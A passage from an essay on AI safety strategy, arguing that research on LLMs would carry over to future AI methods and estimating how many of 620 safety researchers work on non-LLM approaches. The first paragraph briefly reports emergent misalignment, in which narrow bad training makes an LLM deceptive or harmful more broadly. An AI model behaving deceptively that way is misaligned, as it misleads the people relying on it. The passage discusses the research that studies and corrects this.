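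LLMs also have problems that researchers can observe and try to fix. One example is emergent misalignment, in which training an LLM on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can make it deceptive or harmful in ways that the training never rewarded. Researchers discovered this by experimenting on real models, and other groups soon proposed explanations and remedies. Nobody can test and correct ideas this way on a system that hasn't been built. Findings about LLMs may not apply to another method, but people who have learned to run such experiments could do the same on a new system.

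The method may also be only partly new. If a new component gave LLMs an ability they lacked, most existing safety work would still be relevant. Even if something else replaced LLMs, it might well be another neural network.

The present division of effort is not obviously unreasonable either. If returns to effort are logarithmic, effort should be roughly proportional to probability, so a 2% to 20% chance of an unexpected breakthrough would justify having 12 to 124 of the 620 people in the September 2025 count prepare for one. About 42 of them worked on reinforcement learning, theory or brain-like AI, which is within that range. The comparison is crude, because not all of their work is aimed at new methods and some work in other categories would carry over. Someone who put the chance at 10% would want about 20 more people in these areas.
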